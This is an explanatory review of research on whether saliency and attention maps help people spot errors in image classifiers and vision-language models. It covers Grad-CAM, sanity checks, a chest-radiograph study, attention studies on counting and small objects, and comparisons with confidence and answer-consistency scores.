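# Do saliency maps help people detect model failures in image classification and visual question answering?

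## Saliency maps, uncertainty scores and what it means to detect a failure

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that marks the regions said to have influenced a model's output. These models are neural networks, which reach an answer through millions of arithmetic operations, too many for anyone to follow. The maps are meant to help people notice when a model is wrong by showing which parts of the image it relied on.

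*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) includes saliency maps for two photographs that a network labels as containing a train. The first label is correct, and the map highlights the rails beneath the train. The second is wrong, and the map highlights edges that resemble rails. A viewer who sees both maps might conclude that the network uses rails to identify trains, but a viewer who saw only one might not be able to tell whether the label was right.

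Researchers expected from the start that explanations would help people find model failures. In *Grad-CAM*, which introduced the most widely used kind of saliency map, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wrote that explanations should identify a system's failure modes while it is weaker than people, and establish appropriate trust once it performs as well as they do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) still credited explanations with exposing models that merely use biases and shortcuts.

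### Classifying images and answering questions about them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "horse". For most of the 2010s, the standard tool was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones respond to parts of objects. The final layers turn the channels into one score per class, and the softmax formula converts those scores into probabilities that add up to one.

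In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a free-form question about a picture, such as "What color is the umbrella?" In the design that Selvaraju and colleagues describe as typical of the time, one network encodes the picture, a second encodes the question, and a classifier combines the two and picks one of about a thousand answers. The older VQA systems are therefore classifiers too, with answers in place of object labels. Since about 2023, the usual system has been a vision-language model, a large model that takes images and text and generates text instead of choosing from a fixed list.

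Most of the user studies tested older networks. Müller's (2024) systematic review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found that 43 per cent used some version of ResNet, a design from 2015, and 21 per cent used VGG, from 2014.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which 57 per cent of the studies in Müller's review used, builds a map for one class at a time. The user runs the picture through the network and chooses a class *c*, usually the one the network ranked first. The software takes that class's score before the softmax and computes a gradient for every position in every channel of a late convolutional layer. Each gradient measures how much the score would rise if the value at that position rose slightly. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to whole parts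 of objects and still preserve where those parts are in the picture.

Averaging the gradients of channel *k* over all its positions gives the channel a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the class score, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and $Z$ is the number of positions. A positive weight means that more of this channel's pattern would raise the score for the class, and a negative weight means that it would lower it. The map is the positive part of the weighted sum of the channels:

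$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Finally, the software stretches the small grid to the size of the picture and colours it.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the layer has two 2×2 channels. The first is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], so its pattern occurs in the top left corner, and the second is [[0, 0], [0, 4]], so its pattern occurs in the bottom right. If their weights are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is [[1, 0], [0, −1]], and the ReLU turns this into [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The final map is blank in the bottom right corner, even though the evidence against the class there was as strong as the evidence for it in the top left.

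Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative part on purpose. They wanted only the features that raise the score for the class, and they expected negative regions to belong to other objects in the picture. They also found that maps without the ReLU located objects less accurately. These are good reasons if the aim is to locate an object, but someone deciding whether to believe a label may need the missing evidence most. The same paper describes a way to recover it, called counterfactual explanations, which reverses the sign of the gradients and repeats the calculation. In the small example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the new map, [[0, 0], [0, 1]], shows the evidence missing from the standard map.

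The standard map is also coarse. For VGG and the older AlexNet, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in the usual 224 by 224 input. A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, adds fine detail by stretching the map to the size of the image and multiplying it by a pixel-level gradient picture. Software also commonly rescales each map to its own maximum before colouring it, so a label with weak support can have as vivid a map as one with strong support. For example, [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0.1, 0], [0, 0]] look identical after rescaling.

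Because the user chooses the class, Grad-CAM will produce a map for any answer, including a wrong one. In a VQA example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the question asks for the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The map for "red" covers the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covers the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. Selvaraju and colleagues reasonably present this as a sign of how interpretable the maps are, but it also means that several competing answers can each have a sensible-looking map.

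### Other kinds of map

Input gradients, the simplest alternative, show how much the class score would change with each pixel's intensity. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, following set rules, until it is divided among the pixels. In the version that Alqaraawi and colleagues used, red marks support for the label and blue marks evidence against it. LIME treats the model as a black box. It hides patches of the picture in many combinations, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each patch contributed.

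Many VQA models assign weights to image regions while computing an answer, and an attention map shows those weights. The model studied in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) also assigned weights to the words of the question, and people in the experiment saw both sets of weights.

Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, argues that these methods show where a model focuses but not what it perceives there. Müller makes the same point. A map centred on a fox's head is equally consistent with a network that has recognised the species and one that has confused it with a similar species. This limitation matters more because people tend to read a well-placed map as a sign that the answer is correct.

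A saliency map can help a viewer judge a single answer only if the highlighted regions drove the output and differ between right and wrong answers. The viewer also needs some idea of what the map should look like for that picture.

### Confidence and uncertainty scores

The main alternative to a saliency map is a confidence score, the probability a model assigns to its own answer. For a classifier, this is usually the largest softmax value. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) likewise uses the term for the probability of the top answer.

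An uncertainty score is any number meant to rise with the chance of error. One common choice is the entropy of the output, which is large when the model spreads its probability over many answers:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives three possible answers the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.57 bits, and with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 it is 1.57 bits. Another uncertainty score measures disagreement by asking the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it generates its answer, and counting how often the replies differ. This suits vision-language models, which have no fixed list of answers over which to compute a single softmax.

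*It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind such scores. A model is more likely to be right when its confidence is concentrated in its first answer than when it is spread across its top five. In the experiment, people saw the five highest probabilities as a bar chart, without the corresponding answers.

A classifier can give a wrong label a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, and VGG-16 then gave the label "airliner" a probability above 0.9999.

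A model's confidence can also match its accuracy on average without helping people find errors. For example, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are more doubtful. Scores help people detect failures when wrong answers receive lower confidence than right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity and shows in a mathematical model that a person may make better decisions with advice from a less accurate AI than from a more accurate one, if the less accurate AI's confidence better separates its right predictions from its wrong ones.

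### Four different tasks

Experiments on whether saliency maps help people detect model failures have tested quite different judgements, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Failure prediction means judging whether a model's answer for one input is right or wrong. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' version, people saw a picture and a question and, before seeing any answer, guessed whether the model would answer correctly.

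Output prediction means guessing which answer the model will give, right or wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call it knowledge prediction. A person can be good at output prediction and bad at failure prediction, or the reverse. For example, someone may be sure that a model will miscount a crowd but have no idea what number it will give. Anyone can also predict a good classifier's output most of the time by naming the object in the picture, without understanding the classifier. In some experiments the two tasks are the same. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture. A person can see whether the animal is there, so predicting the output also means predicting whether the network will be right.

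Their study also differs from Chandrasekaran's in how it used the maps. People saw maps alongside twelve example pictures, then had to make a prediction about a further picture. This design tests whether maps teach people something general about a network. A map of the picture being judged might help or mislead in other ways.

Bias detection means noticing that a model systematically relies on a feature it should not use. The cause is usually a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not a sound basis for the label. For example, a classifier might separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Bias is a property of the model as a whole, so a person can be right that a model is biased even if none of its answers are wrong. The snow classifier will label every wolf in the snow correctly. Recognising its bias is still valuable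 because it may mislabel wolves on grass, but this is a different task from finding the wrong answers among mostly right ones.

In the fourth situation, the one most people would recognise from ordinary use, a person sees the model's answer and accepts or rejects it. The person can now check the answer against the picture, and needs no further help if the picture is easy. Müller divides studies into those that direct people's attention to the AI and those that direct it to the image, and this situation includes both kinds. If people say whether they agree with a prediction, the task counts as one about the AI, while if they classify the picture with the AI's help, it counts as one about the image.

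Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured both across ten datasets and more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where the AI was right. They kept their own correct judgement in 80 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong.

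### What a fair test needs

A test of saliency maps needs a no-map condition, a comparison group that does the same task without a saliency map. Without this group, nobody can tell what the map contributed, because people also learn from examples, feedback and the picture itself. Alqaraawi and colleagues make this objection to the two experiments on text classifiers in the original LIME paper. Participants used explanations to choose the better classifier and to improve a poor one, but no group attempted these tasks without explanations. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 had a baseline without explanations. A few others compared maps with random guessing, which Müller regards as a weak test.

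In the trust study in the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 people maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, and asked which seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16 scored 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with an older kind of map. The paper describes no group without maps. The result suggests that people can tell a better network from a worse one by its maps. Because the researchers used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, the study can't show that people can spot a wrong answer.

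Alqaraawi and colleagues used a stronger design for their own experiment with 64 people. Everyone worked on the same pictures and saw the same examples. Half of the participants saw saliency maps and half did not, and independently of that, half saw the network's numerical scores for each class. This design isolates the effect of the maps and tests the scores as a rival aid in the same experiment.

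The experimenters also have to know the right verdict. For a single answer, they can compare the model's output with a trusted label. Bias is harder to check because the feature a real model relies on is often unknown. Many researchers therefore plant a bias by putting a spurious correlation into the training data, so they know what a careful observer should find. Even then, somebody has to decide which features are illegitimate. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) similarly argue that people can detect or miss unfair outputs only relative to a chosen standard of fairness.

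Finally, a study should report its results separately for the model's right and wrong answers. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' failure-prediction experiment, a person who said "correct" every time would have scored 58 per cent without catching any errors. Overall accuracy also hides effects that cancel out. Müller found that in tasks that direct attention to the AI, maps usually helped only when the AI's prediction was wrong.

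### Catching more errors without telling them apart

Even separate results need careful reading, because a person can catch more errors either by getting better at telling wrong answers from right ones or by calling more answers wrong. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions based on uncertain evidence, distinguishes the two. Langer and colleagues propose it as a framework for human oversight of AI, in which sensitivity is the ability to detect errors and response bias is the tendency to report them.

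Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that a person calls wrong, and *F* the share of right answers that the same person calls wrong. The usual estimates, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to the question of when language models should act, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so *z* of 50 per cent is 0, *z* of 80 per cent is 0.84, and *z* of 20 per cent is −0.84. Sensitivity, *d′*, is zero for someone who calls the same share of right and wrong answers "wrong". The second quantity, *c*, measures response bias, and a positive value here means reluctance to call an answer "wrong". The formulas assume that the evidence for right and for wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width. They break down at shares of exactly 0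 or 100 per cent, so researchers have to adjust such values when each person judges only a few pictures.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose people judge 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones.

| | Wrong answers called wrong | Right answers called wrong | Overall accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 50% | 20% | 65% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Map, and more suspicion | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
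| Map, and better discrimination | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

The suspicious person catches 30 more errors than the person without a map, but also rejects 30 more right answers, and *d′* is unchanged. A study that measured only overreliance would report a success, because overreliance fell from 50 to 20 per cent. The person with better discrimination catches just as many errors as the suspicious person without rejecting those extra right answers.

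Overall accuracy is an unreliable guide here because it depends on the proportion of errors the experimenters include. If 80 per cent of the answers are right, as they might be in practice, the shift from no map to suspicion lowers accuracy from 74 to 56 per cent. If 80 per cent are wrong, the same shift raises it from 56 to 74 per cent. An experiment that uses mostly errors can therefore make greater suspicion look like a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

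Sensitivity can be low. In Berger and colleagues' data, people in cases of disagreement rejected the AI's answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 66 per cent of the time when it was right, which gives a *d′* of about 0.43. This value is rough because it pools ten datasets, several of them without images. The participants also had no saliency maps.

Suspicion alone does not seem to help much. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify abstract figures or judge whether pictures were real or fake, with advice from a simulated AI that became less accurate partway through. Participants told to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

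Saliency maps can have a similar effect without any instruction. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), people predicted how a classifier would label images. Maps improved their predictions when the classifier was wrong but worsened them when it was right. In both cases, the maps made people less likely to expect the true label. The study interprets this as people recognizing that the AI might be mistaken. That is useful to people who had assumed the classifier would label images as they would, but it does not help them identify which labels to doubt.

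## Whether the maps look different when the model is wrong

If the maps for right and wrong answers look alike, even a skilled viewer can't use them to predict failure. Researchers can check this without recruiting participants. They run a model on images whose correct answers they know, make a map for each of the model's answers, reduce each map to a number, and compare the numbers for right and wrong answers.

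### How overlap limits even a perfect viewer

Some saliency maps for wrong answers usually look like maps for right answers, which limits how well anyone can detect errors from the maps. For example, if a researcher sorted the maps for 100 right and 100 wrong answers by where the heat falls, some maps from both groups would have heat in the same place, and she couldn't use its location to tell them apart.

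| Where the heat falls | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 60 | 50 |
| Partly on the object | 30 | 30 |
| Elsewhere | 10 | 20 |

The best possible rule is to choose the more common verdict in each row. Judging the answers in the first row to be right is correct 60 times, and judging those in the last row to be wrong is correct 20 times. The middle row is a tie, so either verdict is correct 30 times. The total is 110 correct verdicts out of 200, or 55 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

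The map helps even less when most answers are right. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, the last row would hold 80 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Right answers would outnumber wrong ones in every row, so the best rule would be to accept every answer, which is also the best rule without a map. The map could still help someone decide which answers to check first, because a third of those in the last row are wrong, compared with a fifth overall.

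Researchers often summarize such comparisons with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a better-placed map than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal, 1 for a perfect one, and 0.565 for the invented maps. Unlike overall accuracy, it does not depend on the proportion of errors in the test.

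This limit applies only to the number the researcher chose, and any number leaves out part of the map. A viewer also sees the picture, and a map that highlights snow is suspicious if the model predicts "wolf" but not if it predicts "ski slope". A low AUROC for one summary therefore doesn't rule out that another feature of the maps would do better.

### Scrambling the network's weights

A map can only reveal a network's mistakes if it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence using Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs. They replaced the weights of its final layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below as well, and so on until all the trained weights were gone. After each step they made new maps for the same pictures and compared them with the originals, by eye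 and with measures such as the rank correlation between pixels. In another version they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

Once the final layer is randomized, the network's labels are no better than guesses, so a map that explains the labels should change immediately. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did. Guided backpropagation, which produces a sharp, pixel-level picture by discarding negative signals at each layer on the way back to the input, hardly changed until the randomization reached the lower layers. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, failed in the same way. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies them by the image's pixel values. Its maps changed by some measures, but the multiplication kept the outline of the object visible.

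The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that each picture's label was unrelated to its content. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but learns nothing that carries over to new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test too.

These results cast doubt on the trust study in the original Grad-CAM paper, which used Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the two methods that failed. Participants did rate VGG-16 above AlexNet, so the maps must have differed, perhaps because the networks' lower layers differ. But these maps depend very little on the upper layers, where a network turns features into a label.

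The randomization test is easy to pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) showed that uninformative, noise-like maps score well on it, since noise does not resemble the original map either. The test also compares a trained network with a randomized one. Someone checking answers has a network that is easier to trust but a harder task, because they must tell the right answers of a single trained network from its wrong ones.

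### What attributions cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. An attribution method gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a share of the credit for the model's output. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and for a baseline, such as a blank image. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two models. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

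Someone might use these shares to infer how the model behaves near the input, for example whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the score. The theorem shows that, for any rule they use, there are models on which it does no better than guessing.

Two models with a single input pixel show why. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0 in the baseline and 0.5 in the actual input. In model A, the score is twice the brightness. In model B, the score rises twice as fast as in A until it reaches 1.5 at a brightness of 0.375, then falls at the same rate. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness requires the only pixel's attribution to be 1 in both models. Yet if the brightness increases to 0.6, the score rises to 1.2 in model A and falls to 0.6 in model B.

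Any rule that uses only the share gives the same answer for both models. Reading a positive share as a sign that more brightness raises the score is right for A but wrong for B, and the opposite reading is wrong for A. In signal detection terms, *H* equals *F*, so sensitivity is zero.

The argument extends to whole images by linearity. A model can be a sum of one-pixel functions, each shaped like A or B, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP then attribute to each pixel the change in its own function. These attributions depend on the function's values at its start and end points, and don't show how it behaves between those points or just beyond them. The theorem requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, which is a mild requirement because neural networks can easily represent such bent functions.

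The theorem proves that models like B exist, but it doesn't establish how often a classifier trained on real photographs behaves like one. It also doesn't cover standard Grad-CAM, because discarding negative values means that the map no longer adds up to the score. Plain gradients and attention maps aren't covered either. Being outside the theorem doesn't show that any of these methods work better.

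More importantly for failure prediction, the theorem concerns what a model would do if the input changed, not whether its answer is correct. For questions about behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. Someone looking for errors needs only a statistical link between maps and mistakes, which can exist even if the maps are poor guides to the model's workings. Researchers have to measure whether there is such a link.

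### Chest radiographs from three hospitals

Developers of medical classifiers often show a heatmap beside each prediction, assuming that a doctor will notice if the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether the maps contain the information a doctor would need to notice this.

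They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention. The test set had 21,834 NIH radiographs from patients not in the training data, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network judged up to 12 findings per radiograph, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. Panels of three or five radiologists had labelled the Stanford and Hanoi radiographs. The NIH labels came from software that mined written reports, and they contain more mistakes.

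Depending on the network and the site, 47 to 66 per cent of predictions that a finding was present were wrong, so there were many errors for a saliency map to reveal.

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to a number they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the picture that the chest covers}}$$

If 90 per cent of the heat falls on a region that covers 60 per cent of the picture, the enrichment is 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the whole picture gives 1, and a map centred on a marker in the corner gives less than 1. Segmentation software outlined the lungs and heart, and the researchers drew the chest region around them.

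DenseNet-121's typical Grad-CAM map looked anatomically plausible whether the call was right or wrong. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong calls at every site, and fewer than 3 per cent of maps fell below 1. The table gives the AUROC for telling the network's right positive calls from its wrong ones. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and the threshold for calling a finding present. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that used this distance and the network's consistency between a radiograph and its mirror image.

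| Site | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was useless at the first two sites. In Hanoi it carried some information, but less than confidence did, and adding it still made the detector worse. The detector had learned its weights from NIH patients, among whom higher enrichment went with slightly more errors at a given level of confidence. In Hanoi higher enrichment went with fewer errors, so the detector treated it as a sign of error in calls that were more likely to be right. When the researchers refitted the detector on Hanoi labels, enrichment received a positive weight but did not reliably improve detection.

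The reversal probably comes more from the mix of findings than from the maps. Within single findings, enrichment performed close to chance at both sites, with a median AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Some findings tend to produce more concentrated maps than others, and some produce more false calls, so a different mix of findings can create or reverse a link between map concentration and false calls in the pooled data.

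Results for the vision transformer were similar. Its enrichment scores were between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding enrichment to the detector changed the AUROC by less than 0.005 at every site. LIME and SHAP maps, tested on smaller samples, also did little to distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones. For DenseNet-121, their scores were at or below chance at NIH and reached 0.600 and 0.556 in Hanoi. For the transformer, their scores stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

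In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of DenseNet-121's positive calls were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3 per cent. At NIH, selecting by enrichment left a slightly higher share of false calls than keeping every call.

Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomisation test, in which the researchers replaced the final layer with random weights and compared the new maps with the old ones. The correlation was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer. The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, but they still did not reveal errors.

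The way DenseNet-121 computes a class score helps explain why. The network averages each channel over all positions, then takes a weighted sum of the averages to get the score. In such a network, the values in the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. A confident false positive has a high score, so its map has a lot of apparent evidence somewhere in the image. In these radiographs, that evidence was usually in the chest, as it was for true positives.

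When DenseNet-121 judged a disease absent, by contrast, its maps were more concentrated on the chest if the disease was actually present. If high enrichment is treated as a warning, the AUROCs are equivalent to values between 0.65 and 0.78. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these missed findings as cases where strong evidence fell just short of the threshold. Confidence already captures most of this information, but after they refitted the detector with labels from Stanford, enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. This is the study's best result for maps, but a hospital would need its own labelled cases to obtain it.

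The study's main weakness is its coarse measure, enrichment. A map over the healthy lung scores as high as one over the diseased lung, although a radiologist would see the difference. A finer measure is hard to apply to false positives because there is no disease, and so no correct place for the map to highlight. When disease was present, the maps were imprecise. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5 per cent of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1 per cent for the transformer, compared with 88.8 per cent for the radiologists. A doctor who rejected every call with a misplaced peak would therefore reject many correct calls.

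### Attention on the right region, and the wrong answer

Researchers studying vision-language models have mostly looked at attention maps. These models divide the image into patches. At every layer, they assign weights to the patches and to the words of the question. A model has dozens of layers, each with many parallel sets of weights, so it produces hundreds of maps for a single answer. The results depend on which maps researchers use and how they define attention to the right place.

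*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families on pictures in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for the answer. For each layer, the study compared the average attention to patches inside and outside that region, separately for right and wrong answers. In the early layers, attention to the picture was low and showed no clear pattern. In the deeper layers, patches with evidence received much more attention than the rest, even when the answer was wrong.

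In one example from Liu and colleagues, the attention covered the right part of a product photograph, but the model connected the brand name "Logitech" with a "nano receiver". They suggest that the two terms often occur together in the training text and that this association overrode the picture. They also built a method that highlights the regions the model's deep layers attend to most and then asks the question again. Accuracy improved across all four families, which would be unlikely if those layers had usually picked out the wrong region.

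This comparison shows that evidence receives more attention than background whether the model's answer is right or wrong. But a viewer trying to catch errors needs to know how much the maps for right and wrong answers differ. Liu and colleagues present that difference as curves for each layer, not as a score for detecting errors.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a more explicit standard in *R3Sieve*. They used V*Bench, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in high-resolution pictures, with a box around each relevant object. At each of the model's 36 layers, they kept the tenth of the picture with the most attention. They counted an object as covered at that layer if this part included at least half of the object's box, if attention was at least twice as dense inside the box as in the whole picture, and if the picture received at least 1 per cent of all attention.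 An answer passed if every object it concerned was covered in at least one layer.

| Model | Wrong answers | With every object covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 35 | 28 (80.0%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33 | 31 (93.9%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 52 | 44 (84.6%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51 | 41 (80.4%) |

Requiring all the objects to be covered in the same layer removed only one answer per model. Even so, the standard is generous, because each object has 36 chances to pass and a viewer would normally see one map. On the 54 questions about the relation between two marked objects, coverage was lower, at 66.7 to 84.6 per cent of wrong answers, based on 13 to 15 errors per model. Still, well-placed attention in some layer was common among the wrong answers.

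Cao and colleagues also changed the input, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. On questions about an object's attributes, they covered the object with grey and compared the effect with covering an equally large area elsewhere. On the 15 questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered incorrectly, covering the object lowered the correct option's score, relative to the highest-scoring other option, by 1.47 points more than covering the other area did. So the model was using the object to some extent even when its answer was wrong, although the effect across all 115 questions was much larger, at 13.32 points.

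Some of the errors had little to do with where the evidence was in the image. The same model still answered 11.5 per cent of the questions incorrectly when it was given close-up crops of the marked objects. Reordering the answer options with the same crops changed its answers on 16 of the 191 questions. A map that correctly marks the object does not reveal a mistake that depends on the order of the options.

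A model can also fail on counting questions while its attention is in the right place. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time, which had all counted correctly in the unaltered pictures, averaged 17 per cent accuracy on the altered ones. About three quarters of their answers were what common knowledge would suggest. The researchers also examined the last layer's attention in one smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found that it was often on the right region even when the count was wrong.

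### Evidence that attention does differ

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the same problem, suggests the opposite. It uses 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, while people scored above 97 per cent on both. In 77 per cent of their mistakes on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number for that animal or object.

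The researchers had marked the parts to be counted, so they could measure how much attention those parts received. In the models they examined, the parts received less attention when the model gave the usual number than when it counted correctly. Increasing that attention inside the model reduced the bias toward the usual number, which suggests that the lower attention contributes to the errors and isn't just a side effect.

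This is compatible with the earlier findings, because the ears can receive more attention than the background whether the answer is right or wrong, and still receive less when it is wrong than when it is right. A viewer may not be able to see the difference, however. If the software rescales each map to its own maximum, a general drop in attention to the picture disappears and only a shift between regions is visible. Alzahrani and colleagues also had marked boxes and many pairs of pictures to compare, whereas a user has one map and no reference for how strong the attention should be.

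The blurring experiment in the same study suggests why the attention may still look reasonable. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. The model seems to give the usual number once it recognises the animal, and it can recognise a rabbit from its ears. An attention map should therefore highlight the ears whether the model counts them or identifies the rabbit and gives the usual number.

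### Sharp maps and repeated answers

People may also judge a map by its shape, taking a single compact spot as a sign that the model has located the relevant part of the image. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, using three open models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

The sharpness of each map was measured with entropy, which is low when the attention is concentrated on a few patches. Fragmentation was the number of separate clusters formed by the patches that hold the top 30 per cent of the attention. Neither measures whether the attention is on the right object. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for fragmentation (95 per cent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). If there is any relation, it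 is too small to be useful to a viewer.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations and intervals, from the same three models and 3,090 questions. Most of the researchers are also the same. The two papers describe one experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Both accounts include a small analysis of individual answers from LLaVA-1.5. In about 15 per cent of its failures, the attention formed one tight cluster on the relevant object. For example, the model answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair, although its attention was entirely on one. In about 22 per cent of its correct answers, the attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. Both mismatches therefore occur, but to conclude that well-placed attention is uninformative, one would need to know how often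 correct answers have equally good maps. The longer account describes the sample as 100 failures, so it is unclear how many correct answers the 22 per cent is based on.

The models' answers depended on the patches they attended to. When Mann and colleagues masked the most heavily attended 30 per cent of patches, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. But the shape of the attention did not show whether the models would interpret those patches correctly.

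The researchers then compared several signals on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. They used its adversarial version, in which the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness and fragmentation of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
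| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement between ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
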